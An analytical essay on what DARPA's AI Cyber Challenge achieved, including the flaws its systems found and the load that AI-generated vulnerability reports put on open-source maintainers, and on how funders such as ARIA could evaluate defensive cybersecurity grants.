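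Chin and colleagues wrote OSS-CRS to remove these barriers. It can run any system adapted to it on more than 1,000 projects that already use the OSS-Fuzz format. Diecks (2026) reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, took in the project in April 2026. OpenSSF also hosts FuzzingBrain, so at least two of the contest's products have a home that does not depend on a prize.

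In the published accounts, though, nearly everyone running the systems helped build them. DARPA had hoped for wider use. In the agency's podcast *AIxCC* (2025), DARPA's Kathleen Fisher says that people anywhere can download the systems and start patching their software the same day. Trail of Bits made this easiest, with a version of its system that runs on a laptop.

### The real flaws from the final

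DARPA first counted 18 real flaws in the final, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a nonprofit that arranges security reviews, hired the firm Ada Logics to check the findings before anyone contacted maintainers. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that Ada Logics reproduced 27.

Maintainers do not always want reports of reproducible flaws. Some of the 27 were not security problems by the project's own standards. Apache POI, for example, warns users to expect any kind of error when it processes a document, so an input that merely causes an error is not a vulnerability there. OSS-Fuzz had already found another flaw, which the project had not fixed. Maintainers had repaired several more before the reports arrived, probably because the contest teams had given those projects new fuzzing harnesses, which then found the same bugs. In those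 cases, ordinary fuzzing with a small test program found the bugs at far lower cost than a cyber reasoning system.

Woeste does not say how many of the contest's patches maintainers merged. CyberScoop reports that all 11 patches in DARPA's original count were for Java programs, so the systems patched 11 of 12 real flaws in Java and none of the six in C. The unpatched flaws may have been more dangerous, because a mistake in C can let an attacker corrupt a program's memory, which Java mostly prevents.

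### The integration prizes

DARPA and ARPA-H set aside $1.4m to get the finalists to use their systems on software that critical infrastructure relies on. DARPA planned to pay in steps of $10,000, up to $200,000 per team. It reviewed each team's proposals to check that the software was important and tracked the team's dealings with the maintainers, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site. By the time the program ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and DARPA had awarded $830,000.

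Cybersecurity Dive describes the $10,000 as a maximum per project, but 30 to 40 projects at that amount would account for less than half of the total, unless several teams won money for the same project. The total is exactly $10,000 for each of the 83 vulnerabilities, so DARPA probably paid per vulnerability. If so, the prize rewarded careful discovery and disclosure, although the word "integration" suggests that it rewarded a hospital or water company for running a system.

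The teams left 41% of the money unclaimed. Running costs are unlikely to be the reason, since Team Atlanta had spent about $3,300 per correct patch in the final. It is more likely that the teams' members had too little time to choose targets, check results and talk to maintainers.

### Reaching hospitals and utilities

DARPA also introduced the teams to critical infrastructure operators, with "varying degrees of success", Tyler Nighswander of Theori told Cybersecurity Dive. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five operators. Some did not understand how the systems would work on their equipment, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others were interested but could not get permission.

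The most successful case was a partnership between Trail of Bits and the US health department to find flaws in medical devices. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits says the partnership has fixed many vulnerabilities. The company had to build a new system for the job because its contest entry, Buttercup, reads source code, and medical device software usually comes only in compiled form. DARPA had used compiled programs in the Cyber Grand Challenge but switched to source code for the later contest. This made the contest more useful to open-source maintainers but less useful to the hospitals that ARPA-H wanted to protect.

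Hospitals still benefit indirectly, because device makers build open-source components into their products. DARPA's Carney says fixing those components has helped start conversations with companies that had shown no interest.

### What the teams say they have fixed

Three of the finalists have published counts of the flaws they found in real software after the contest:

| Team | Flaws found | Projects | Confirmed by maintainers | Fixed |
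|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing Brain | 62 | 26 | 43 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta | 25 | 16 | 17 | 9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | Linux kernel and others | Not given | Not given |

These add up to 109, more than the 83 that all seven teams recorded under the integration prizes. DARPA accepted only software it considered important, and the two totals cover different periods, so they don't conflict.

The row for Fuzzing Brain is the easiest to check because the team's page, FuzzingBrain, links many entries to public bug reports and repairs. The team rated 22 of the flaws high or critical and 32 medium. Maintainers of the printing system CUPS fixed all six flaws that the team reported, and those of Apache Avro, a tool for storing data, fixed all three. Maintainers of the Linux Bluetooth software BlueZ had fixed none of five. The slower projects that the team names also include two close to physical infrastructure,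 a library for industrial controllers and a program that connects vehicles with traffic signals.

The same page gives attackers some help because it lists the type of each flaw and often its location, including for high-severity flaws with no reported fix. Some of that information was already in public bug trackers, but a funder could still make awards conditional on teams waiting for a fix, or for an agreed deadline, before publishing.

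These records show that particular flaws existed and that maintainers repaired them, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the method works. Fuzzing Brain reports flaws across all the projects it tested and lists no project where it found none, and a team has little reason to write about a month in which it found nothing. A funder could correct for this by having each team register its targets in advance and report on every one.

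The effect on attacks is even harder to infer from such a list, since it depends on how many flaws remain. Suppose the team's table lists six flaws that the maintainers fixed, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw in the program, independently of the others. If the program had 10 flaws before the fixes, the chance that the attacker finds at least one falls from 65% to 34%. If it had 600, the attacker is almost certain to find one both before and after the fixes.

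### Attackers

A funder worried about dual use needs to know whether criminals have used the released systems. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, describes two cases from 2026. In February an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into devices with stolen or weak passwords. In June investigators described a laboratory in which AI agents tested malicious code against security products. Neither summary mentions a system from the contest.

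The absence of reported misuse is weak evidence that nobody has misused one of these systems. Investigators usually see how an intruder got in, not which tool found the vulnerability months earlier, and criminals do not publish their methods. For a while, the obstacles that stopped maintainers from running the systems probably discouraged attackers too, but OSS-CRS lowers those obstacles for both groups.

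In GAO's February case, the attacker relied on weak passwords and devices that did not require a second login step. Repairing software flaws would not have stopped the attack, which suggests that the contest matters least against attacks of this kind.

### The 2016 winner

The Cyber Grand Challenge ended in 2016, so its results can be followed over ten years. ForAllSecure, which Carnegie Mellon University researchers had founded before the contest, won with a system called Mayhem. The company later sold Mayhem as a software-testing product, and the Defense Department became a customer.

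The contracts are evidence that a contest entry can become something people pay for. They don't show how many military systems became harder to attack. The company existed before the contest, so it might have found the same customers without winning. The contest gave it prize money and a public demonstration against strong rivals, which probably made the sale easier.

The contest also trained people. Nighswander, who was on the winning team in 2016, competed for Theori in the AI Cyber Challenge. The academic team Shellphish reached both finals. A funder who in 2018 judged the first contest by counting deployed systems would have missed this effect, which took seven years to appear.

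### How much would have come anyway

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023, when few people expected language models to find serious flaws in large programs. Fisher says that the entrants themselves were skeptical and expected traditional program analysis to win. By the time the systems were public, AI companies were getting similar results without a prize:

| Work | When | Reported result |
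|---|---|---|
| CodeMender, Google's patching agent | By October 2025 | 72 fixes contributed to open-source projects |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox | Early 2026 | 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | One week in mid-2026 | 64 proposed code changes and 51 bug reports across 19 projects |
| MDASH, a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft | November 2026 | 99 checked reports for six projects |

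The CodeMender figure comes from Zorz (2026), *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, and the GPT-5.5-Cyber figure comes from Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Patch the Planet provides the most evidence on the counterfactual. Trail of Bits had built the second-best system in the contest, but less than a year later it led its announcement with a commercial model. It also assigned dozens of engineers to the project, so the week's results can't be credited to the model alone.

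The finalists argue for their own systems on price. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on a commercial model without noticing and get little useful in return. He may be right, though his company competes for that money. The open systems also depend on the same suppliers, as Zhang and colleagues found that about 94% of the finalists' spending on AI models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Any saving comes from using the models more carefully, which the AI companies can copy.

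The prize's share of the credit for a tool can be roughly estimated as 1 − c, where c is the term from the selection rule, read here as the share of the tool's useful life that would have come without the prize. By February 2026, about six months after the final, the best general coding agent roughly matched the finalists' combined patching, though under easier conditions. If the contest brought such tools forward by six months and they stay useful for three years, c is about 0.83, and the prize deserves credit for roughly a sixth of their value. If it brought them forward by 18 months, it deserves credit for half.

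That estimate may be too harsh, because the contest could have influenced the companies it is compared with. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all supported it, and their staff could see which techniques worked. Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, lists both Microsoft and Georgia Tech as affiliations in the 2026 study of the contest, and two of his co-authors also list Microsoft. Microsoft then helped run the MDASH pilot. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the companies would have made the same progress without the contest, although none of this proves that MDASH grew out of it.

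The prize also left things that AI companies had less reason to make. Researchers still compare new tools on the contest's 63 planted flaws, whose answers are known. OSS-CRS lets them run rival systems under the same budget. Others can also reuse the process Ada Logics followed, in which outsiders reproduce each flaw before a maintainer hears about it. All three probably have a much lower c than the seven systems, although DARPA awarded points only for the systems' results.

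### Finding, checking and fixing

The projects now receive more reports than they can handle. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and has since received as many as 70 in a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Of just over 400 reports in 12 months, 43 led to an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The rest still needed an expert's attention, and proving that nobody can exploit a flaw is often harder than proving that someone can.

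The experience of curl shows that better vulnerability reports can still burden maintainers. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's lead developer, describes an initial flood of confident reports about functions that did not exist. curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. The quality then rose, but the volume stayed high. Stenberg now finds the reports accurate often enough but weak on whether a bug matters for security, and he receives duplicates because several people run the same tools. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and better ones take longer. The reports "rarely contain fixes", but he says confirmed flaws are usually quick to fix.

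If a report takes one day on average, which is within Stenberg's range, nine a month would take less than half of one engineer's time, and seventy would take the full time of more than three engineers, not counting repairs. Curl stopped accepting security reports for part of the summer so that its maintainers could rest. Google closed its reward program for open-source flaws to new submissions from 1 October, after a rise in invalid reports, and will reconsider early in 2027, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that, in a Linux Foundation survey, AI-generated submissions affected large projects most, and those projects' maintainers named burnout as their top concern.

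Some maintainers want patches most of all. Chin and colleagues recount how the developers of FFmpeg, a video tool, criticized Google for sending them valid bugs without fixes. Fuzzing Brain also found that maintainers responded fastest to reports with a short test case and a proposed patch. But its own counts suggest that confirmation was the bigger obstacle. Maintainers had not confirmed 19 of its 62 reports, whereas only seven of the 43 confirmed flaws were still waiting for a fix. Team Atlanta had eight unconfirmed reports and eight confirmed flaws waiting for a fix.

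Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports in the MDASH pilot. According to the Czech news article *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software* (Centrum.cz), there were 9,791 raw findings, and each report included a proposed fix. Software removed duplicates and sorted the remaining findings, which security specialists then reviewed. By 15 November maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99. The reports amounted to about 1% of the raw findings, which is a good argument for paying people to review the tools' findings before they reach maintainers.

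After a maintainer publishes a fix, users still have to install it. Kumari's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* summarizes a report by IBM and Red Hat. The report cites a study that found serious flaws in applications took an average of about 55 days to fix. Another study found that half of the flaws in borrowed components were still there after 358 days. IBM and Red Hat also estimated that repairing 285,000 applications affected by a hypothetical flaw in a common Java component would take 5.7 million hours and cost $712.5m, or 20 hours and $2,500 for each application. Team Atlanta spent about $3,300 to write a patch, which has to be written only once. Even if AI made patches free, almost all of the cost of dealing with such a flaw would remain. IBM and Red Hat sell services in this area, so their estimate may be high, but it would have to be many thousands of times too high to change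 that conclusion.

DARPA gave more points for a patch than for a proof of vulnerability, reasonably judging that flaws were being found faster than they were fixed. In 2026, popular open-source projects are short of people to check reports and install fixes. Another general tool for finding flaws would do little for these projects, and could make things worse without funding to check its output. In March the Linux Foundation announced $12.5m in grants from companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, partly to help with the reports. Finding flaws is still the obstacle for the compiled code inside medical devices, where Trail of Bits had to start again, and a new tool there could be very useful.

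The work of installation also matters for ARIA's proofs. Switching to a verified component takes more work than installing one patch, but a component free of a whole class of flaws needs fewer patches afterwards. If each patch takes 20 hours to install, a hospital that spends 100 hours on the switch recovers that time once it has avoided five patches.

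## Studies of grants and prizes, and how to evaluate a defensive program

The records of use after the AI Cyber Challenge cover the teams that won money, so they provide little evidence of what would have happened without the prize. Economists have measured the effects of other grants and prizes, but mostly on patents, revenue and investment. Those measures don't show whether a hospital has become harder to break into, so a defensive program can learn more from the economists' methods than from their results.

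### Applicants on either side of the funding line

A funder cannot measure the effect of its grants by comparing winners with losers, because it tried to pick the better applicants. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, avoided this problem in a study of the US Department of Energy's grants to small firms under the federal Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program. Officials ranked the applicants, and Howell compared firms just above the funding line with those just below it. If 12 firms apply and there is money for three, the third and fourth are probably much alike, but only one of them gets a grant.

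Economists call this method regression discontinuity. The researcher estimates how success changes with rank on each side of the funding line and measures the jump at the line. In an invented example, firms two places below the line succeed 8% of the time, firms one place below 9%, firms one place above 19% and firms two places above 20%. The winners' average is 11 percentage points higher than the losers'. Success rises by one point per place on either side of the line, and the two groups are two places apart on average, so rank accounts for 2 of the 11 points and the grant's effect is 9 points.

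Howell had rankings from 1995 to 2013 for the Department of Energy's programs in renewable energy, energy efficiency and fossil energy, according to her report for the department (2019). A draft of her study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), estimated that an award raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. Awards also had large positive effects on patents and revenue. The effects were stronger for firms short of money. Howell thinks the grants worked by paying for prototypes, and probably not by signaling to investors that a firm was good.

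The method fails if the firms just above the line were already different from those just below it. Howell checks for this in her online appendix. She predicts each firm's later success from what was known beforehand, such as its age, location, patents and earlier venture capital, and plots the prediction against rank. A jump at the line would suggest such a difference.

Her result shows how much a funder can overstate its effect by counting all its winners' successes. If 19% of funded firms raise venture capital and 10% would have done so anyway, the grants caused 9 of every 19 successes, and c in the net-value rule is about 0.53. At $150,000 a grant, the size in the program's later years, it takes about 11 grants, or $1.7m, to produce one additional venture-backed firm.

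The estimate applies only to firms near the cutoff. The top-ranked applicant might have found money elsewhere, in which case the grant did less for it. The method also requires a clear cutoff, which DARPA's 2024 semifinal had: the seven highest-scoring teams each won $2m and the eighth did not. But that was a single competition, and Howell had 18 years of them. At ARIA, the program director assembles a portfolio instead of funding proposals by score, so an evaluator could use the method there only if the director also recorded which rejected proposals came closest to being funded.

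### How much to specify, and who should choose

A program director has to decide how precisely to tell applicants what to build. From 2018, the US Air Force ran conventional SBIR competitions, in which it specified what it wanted, alongside open ones, in which firms suggested ideas. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compares the two, using regression discontinuity within each competition and government records from 2003 to 2019.

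Open awards increased both commercial innovation and the military's adoption of new technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology and created more "program lock-in", in which firms keep winning awards from the same program. Howell and colleagues present evidence that openness matters apart from any effect of attracting different firms, such as younger ones.

ARIA's cybersecurity call falls between the two kinds, since teams propose the component but have to use AI and proofs. DARPA specified much more in the AI Cyber Challenge, so a team that thought hospitals most needed help with the compiled software inside medical devices could not propose that. The Air Force result is a reason to let some teams choose their own problem. But a funder that does so cannot settle the question of misuse when it writes the call. It does not yet know what teams will propose, so someone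 has to estimate how much each proposal would help attackers.

Open calls also give more power to the people who choose projects. ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research, gives its program directors much the same freedom as ARIA does. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, used the agency's internal records to compare the directors' choices with a portfolio chosen by traditional peer review. The directors tended to fund proposals on which experts disagreed more, and they appeared to prefer proposals that reviewers called "creative". Goldstein and Kearney found no significant drop in short-term project performance as a result.

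This is encouraging for ARIA, though the evidence is limited. Performance can be observed only for funded projects, and "no significant cost" can mean that there was too little data to detect one. The study is a working paper, and Goldstein and Kearney disclose that Kearney is an investor with a firm that backs some companies ARPA-E has funded.

Disagreement among reviewers affects how much a score can tell a funder. Let ρ be the share of the variation in individual scores that comes from differences between proposals that reviewers agree on. The same share for the average of k reviewers is:

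reliability = kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

ARIA has at least four people score each full proposal. If the correlation between two reviewers' scores, ρ, is 0.2, which is an assumed value, the average of four scores has a reliability of 0.8 ÷ 1.6 = 0.5. Half of the variation in average scores would then be noise, and reducing that to a fifth would take 16 reviewers. A funder is unlikely to hire 16 reviewers for a £3m project, so the order of closely matched proposals is partly luck. That makes selection less accurate, but it helps with evaluation, because the proposals that narrowly lost are a fair comparison group for those that narrowly won.

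In a defensive program, the reason reviewers disagree also matters. Suppose three reviewers score a proposal 9, 9 and 2. If the third reviewer doubts that the work is possible, the worst outcome is a wasted grant, and the ARPA-E directors' habit of taking such risks makes sense. If the third reviewer has attacked systems for a living and thinks criminals would use the result first, other people could be harmed. ARIA's reviewers score each criterion separately, so ARIA could distinguish the two cases by adding a criterion for attackers' use of the result.

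Discretion suits some fields better than others. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) argues that the approach of DARPA and its imitators fits research with a clear mission, in a young technology, where the existing system of innovation works poorly. AI-written proofs for critical software arguably still fit that description. AI tools for finding software flaws fit it in 2023, but by 2026 several large companies were competing to build them.

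### Prizes

*Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) studied the innovation prizes that the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered at its annual competitions from 1839 to 1939. The prizes attracted many more competitors and improved the quality of patents at the time.

Simply comparing fields with and without prizes would mislead here too, because organizers tend to offer prizes in fields that are already exciting. But for part of the period the society rotated its prize categories on a strict schedule, regardless of which fields were fashionable. The effect on patents was especially clear for the rotated categories. A security funder could copy this cheaply. If it planned contests for industrial controllers, medical devices and network equipment, it could draw lots for the order and compare the fields that had held contests with those still waiting.

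In the working paper *Inducement prizes and innovation*, Brunt and colleagues wrote that the redirection of existing inventive work could not explain the boost in invention, but their later abstract said it could explain part of it. The difference matters less for a defensive program than for a general one, because a contest that draws engineers from advertising software into security has achieved something even if it creates no new engineers. It has achieved much less if it draws them away from maintaining the software it is meant to protect.

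Medals worked better than money in these Victorian farm machinery competitions. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas warn in their conclusion, excerpted in *Economics of Innovation* (2012), that sponsors of very large modern prizes assume inventors respond mainly to money, although research costs typically exceed the prize. If recognition also matters more than money in security contests, DARPA could have kept the public ranking, cut the $4m first prize and spent more on getting the systems into use. Victorian contests are weak evidence for that, though, and a small university team may have entered DARPA's contest only because the semifinal money could pay its staff.

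Khan reaches a less favorable view in *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes that the Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850. For a time the society barred patented inventions, and inventors of commercially valuable things typically chose patents over prizes. DARPA's open-source rule creates a similar choice, since a company with a system it can sell gives up some of its advantage by entering. Trail of Bits and Theori entered anyway, but an evaluator should still ask which security companies stayed out and why, because a contest that the strongest developers avoid gives a poor picture of what is possible.

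### What carries over to defense

None of these studies measured attacks prevented. In the hypothetical comparison between a flaw finder and a verified component, the flaw finder would probably raise more venture capital, produce more patents and earn more revenue, because companies pay for such tools. That would be true even if some of the customers were criminals. A defensive program that judged projects by these measures would tend to favor the ones that need its money least.

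The Air Force study comes closest to measuring defensive benefit because it measures military adoption, and a defensive tool has to be in use before it can protect anyone. But militaries also adopt weapons, so adoption is evidence of defensive benefit only when the funder knows how the tool could help an attacker.

Howell's finding that grants do more for firms short of money probably applies to defensive programs too. It suggests looking first at volunteer maintainers and small nonprofits, whose work is least likely to happen without a grant, and it is consistent with the rule's emphasis on the counterfactual. Her study design is the easiest part to reuse, because it requires only that the funder keep its rankings of applicants.

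### What to record before the awards

An evaluation has to begin before the funder chooses. Once a project has succeeded or failed, reviewers will find it hard to remember what they expected. For each shortlisted proposal, the funder could fill in a form like this one, with invented entries for a verified SSH server:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Possible users | 200,000 organizations that run their own servers |
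| Share using it 12 and 36 months after the project ends | 1% and 10% |
| Attacks it should end | Break-ins by sending malformed messages before login |
| Extra cost to an attacker | About 20 days to find another way in |
| Help to an attacker who uses the result | Almost none from the server; the proof tools could expose flaws in older servers |
| Chance of getting the same thing without the grant | 0.3 for defenders, 0.9 for attackers |

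Forecasts can be useful even when they are wrong. If 10% of the organizations were forecast to install the server within three years and only 1% did, the funder can discount similar forecasts in the next round.

The funder should complete the same form for proposals it later rejects. It should keep each reviewer's score as well as the average, the director's own ranking of proposals for the last few places, and a sentence on why each close proposal lost. ARIA already requires its directors to justify their selections internally, so much of this may exist in some form. The file can stay private to protect applicants. To make any later change to the forecasts detectable, the funder can publish a cryptographic hash of the file on the day of the awards. A hash is a short string computed from the file, and it changes if even one word of the file does.

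### What to measure afterwards

Runners-up provide the best available evidence of what would have happened without the funding. A year after the decision, the funder should ask each of them whether it built the component anyway, with whose money and how much later. ARIA asks applicants whether they are seeking other money for the same project, which gives it a starting point for this follow-up. Unsuccessful teams have little reason to reply, and those that gave up may be the least likely to. A small payment for answering would help, as would asking every applicant to agree to a follow-up before the results are known.

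The funder should choose how to measure adoption, and in what population, when it makes the award, so that the team cannot adjust the definition later. Downloads are a poor measure because automated build systems fetch the same program thousands of times. For SSH, a better measure is the software that each server identifies to anyone who connects. A researcher can scan the internet to estimate the verified server's share of public machines, though not of those behind firewalls. Software that confines AI agents gives no such signal, so an evaluator would have to survey organizations that run agents.

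Average time to patch can mislead if it leaves out flaws that are still open. Suppose maintainers fixed six of ten reported flaws after 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 days, and four are still open after a year. The average for the fixed flaws is 35 days, but the median for all ten is 55. A team that reports only the average looks faster if it never fixes its hardest flaws. For defenders, evaluators should also measure how long it takes for half of the affected machines to get the fix.

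The evaluator should also test how much the output helps attackers. A trial with professional attackers could have done this for the AI Cyber Challenge. Twelve attackers could each work on four targets, two with the tool and two without, chosen at random, for a total of 24 attempts of each kind. Twelve maintainers could do the same with repairs. If the tool cut the attackers' time by 60% and the maintainers' by 20%, the funder would have a strong reason to give maintainers the tool some months before everyone else. The funder should decide before the trial what results would justify this head start, because afterward the team will have a finished tool that it wants to release.

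The last choice to make in advance is when to look. For ARIA's cybersecurity projects, the schedule could be:

| Date | What the evaluator checks |
|---|---|
| Day of the awards | Seals the forecasts, the scores and the director's order |
| November 2027, when the program ends | Red-team results and the trial with attackers and maintainers |
| November 2028 | First count of users; answers from runners-up |
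| November 2030 | Users, time to patch, known misuse |

The 2028 review would come when ARIA can first reassign the commercial rights to neglected components and needs to know which ones have stalled. Fixed dates also prevent a funder from choosing to announce results only when they look good.

### Too few projects to compare

Suppose that 20% of runners-up get their component into use without the grant and 40% of funded teams do so with it. That would be a large effect, about the size of Howell's. The funder wants an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none. A standard formula gives the number of projects needed in each group:

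n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.2 and p₂ is 0.4, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The result is 7.84 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04 = 78.4, so the evaluator needs 79 funded projects and 79 runners-up.

ARIA called for three to six blue teams and later reported eight projects. It spent £22m on those eight, and at that rate 79 projects would cost about £217m, nearly four times the whole Safeguarded AI program's budget. With eight projects in each group and the same true rates, there is about a 27% chance that the funded teams would do no better than the runners-up, even if the grants doubled adoption. If none of the eight runners-up succeeded, at least five of the eight funded teams would have to succeed for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a standard exact test.

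Counting components instead of teams helps less than it seems to. Eight teams working for eight cycles could produce 64 components, but one team's components share its skills, contacts and often code. If the correlation between the outcomes of two components from the same team is 0.5, the 64 components provide about as much information as 14 independent ones (64 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.5)).

Funders of small grants are in a better position. At $50,000 each, 79 grants cost just under $4m, less than the $4.5m to $5.5m a year that the Foresight Institute once put into grants. Such a funder could choose by lottery among proposals that its advisers rate about equally, then track the ones that lose. But a neuroscience project and a security tool have no common measure of adoption, so Foresight would have to fund one kind of work for a year or more to get a usable answer.

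The shortage of projects does not limit the trial with attackers, because the evaluator counts attempts rather than projects. The same is true when an evaluator puts verified and ordinary servers side by side on the internet and records how often intruders get into each. Both tests can clearly show how well one tool works, but they cannot show whether the funder picks tools well.

### What a small program can still learn

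With eight projects, an evaluator can compare cases closely. If a funded team verified an SSH server and a close runner-up had proposed a verified web gateway, the evaluator can follow both through each step to protection. The evaluator can ask operators who installed the server whether they knew about the proof, whether it affected their decision, what software they replaced, and whether intruders had ever broken in through that software. If most operators say they switched for better performance, the proof did not cause most of the adoption, even if many operators installed the server. It helps to write down beforehand which answers would count against the program.

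Forecasts let an evaluator check a director's judgment even when a program has few projects, because the director can make several forecasts about each one. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a director gives each of eight projects a 70% chance of having 100 organizations as users by November 2028, and three reach that number. The score is (3 × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7²) ÷ 8 = 0.34. A forecast of 50% for every project would have scored 0.25, so the director was badly overconfident. With ten questions for each project, including some about attackers, the evaluator would have 80 forecasts. They would not be independent, but they would show whether the director is worse at predicting adoption or misuse.

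Funders could also pool their records. ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects, the seven AI Cyber Challenge finalists, the AI Safety Fund's 11 grantees in one round and the UK AI Security Institute's 20 grants total 46, which is still short of 79, and many of them are not security projects. The UK AI Security Institute also has a comparison group, which the others lack, because it reported shortlisting 82 applications for its 20 grants. Twenty funded projects and 62 runners-up give about as much statistical information as 30 in each group. An evaluator could then expect to detect a rise in adoption from 20% to a little over 50%, but only an exceptionally effective program would produce a rise that large.

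Pooling works only if the funders ask the same questions. A shared definition of a user, a shared date for counting users, and separate counterfactual estimates for attackers and defenders would be enough to begin with. The funders could still disagree about what counts as a good project. If several programs then rotated topics or ran small lotteries at the same time, they would produce comparisons that no single funder could afford.

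### Official evaluation plans

ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) describes two parts of an evaluation plan. ARIA has a new annual evaluation of each program, which informs decisions about where to invest next, and new benchmarks for tracking each project's progress and speed. It also listed managing its portfolio "too passive[ly]" among its top strategic risks. Its internal auditors, Forvis Mazars, examined the controls for monitoring programs and gave them the highest of four ratings, with one low-priority action. The audit is evidence that ARIA monitors its projects properly, but it doesn't show whether those projects protect anyone.

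For the cybersecurity projects, ARIA plans an interim milestone and workshop after the first three eight-week cycles and a final reporting period in late 2027. It wants the red team's reports to be clear enough to serve as a credible outside record of how each component held up. The red team will also advise on the evaluation's design and the end-of-program assessments. Attackers know a lot about testing systems, but a red team that helps design the evaluation is partly judging how thorough its own work was. ARIA's criteria for success include the credibility of each path to adoption, but the call sets no target number of users or date for counting them.

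ARIA's agency-wide measures are less closely tied to defense. In Grove (2026), *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?*, Pippy James, then ARIA's chief product officer, describes interim measures of community, capability and capital flows. She reports that ARIA's work had already led to 15 new companies and that nine others had set up a UK headquarters. Capital flows are similar to the outcome Howell measured, but ARIA's measure lacks her comparison group, and some of those companies might have started anyway. A verified proof checker could also matter more to security than most of them without ever attracting an investor.

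DARPA's detailed scoring guides for its contest cover how to rank systems during the competition, but an evaluator needs other records to learn what the contest changed. Economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called the agency "very resistant to systematic evaluation" in a 2019 study quoted in Grove's article. The science policy writer Terence Kealey asks the counterfactual question in the same article, whether DARPA moved technology "faster than it would otherwise have gone".

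An outside committee has reviewed such an agency before. For the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the committee used quantitative analysis, case studies, and interviews with current and former program directors to examine how ARPA-E chose projects and what those projects achieved. A similar panel with access to ARIA's rejected proposals could do most of the evaluation that is possible with only eight projects.

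An outside panel would also make the assessment more independent. Kathleen Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, created DARPA's HACMS program, which ARIA cites as proof that verified software can withstand attack. Matt Clifford, who chairs ARIA's board, designed the def/acc program for startups. Both are well qualified, and nothing suggests that either has influenced an assessment. But both have publicly argued for the kind of work ARIA would be judging, and someone without that history would find it easier to report a failure.

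### Does evaluation make funders cautious?

ARIA's founders wanted it to escape the paperwork and targets of ordinary research funding. Dominic Cummings, the adviser who championed the agency, asked for "extreme freedom" from bureaucracy, according to Grove. ARIA's founding law lets it give particular weight to research with a high risk of failure. The concern is that measuring results would discourage such research. A director who knows that someone will count users in 2028 has a reason to verify a component that already has customers rather than a harder one.

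When MPs were considering the bill to create the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the Labour MP Chi Onwurah welcomed the idea of oversight as "an enabler rather than a burden", according to Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (Second sitting) Debate* (2021). But in another Parallel Parliament transcript, a witness, Professor Glover, suggested that "maybe we should not try" to measure early success, though she would still expect ARIA's leader to study who was applying and how many fields they came from.

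A funder who counts successes can favor safe projects over riskier ones that prevent more harm on average. Suppose one director backs five projects that each have a 20% chance of preventing 500 units of harm, and another backs five that each have a 90% chance of preventing 50. The first director can expect one success and 500 units of harm prevented, while the second can expect 4.5 successes and 225 units. An evaluator who counts successes will praise the second director, although the first prevents more than twice as much harm on average.

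Judging directors on the accuracy of their forecasts removes most of this bias. The first director predicted that four of the five projects would fail, so four failures count in her favor. If she had claimed a 90% chance of success for each, the same results would count against her. This rewards directors for being honest about risk, so ARIA can give them as much freedom to take risks as it likes.

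ARPA-E's experience offers some evidence that a funder can review projects closely and still back ambitious ones. Steven Chu, who set up the agency as US energy secretary, told Grove that it reviewed projects every quarter, stopped those that were not working, and did not hold a failed project against a scientist who applied again. He wanted teams to start with the part most likely to make the project fail, because researchers who want a good progress report tend to start with the easy parts. Chu is defending his own agency, but his account is consistent with Goldstein and Kearney's finding that its directors chose the more contested proposals.

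The reply is weaker for the earliest research. Nobody can sensibly estimate the probability that a new theory of proof will protect a hospital, and a director required to do so might avoid such work. A funder can exempt its basic research budget from these estimates and ask only whether other researchers are using the results.

The case for tolerating failure is also weaker when attackers could use the technology. Tolerance makes sense when failure means lost money, but a tool that criminals use can harm people who never agreed to the risk. A funder can therefore forgive a director for a component that nobody installed and still require a full account of one that made attacks easier.
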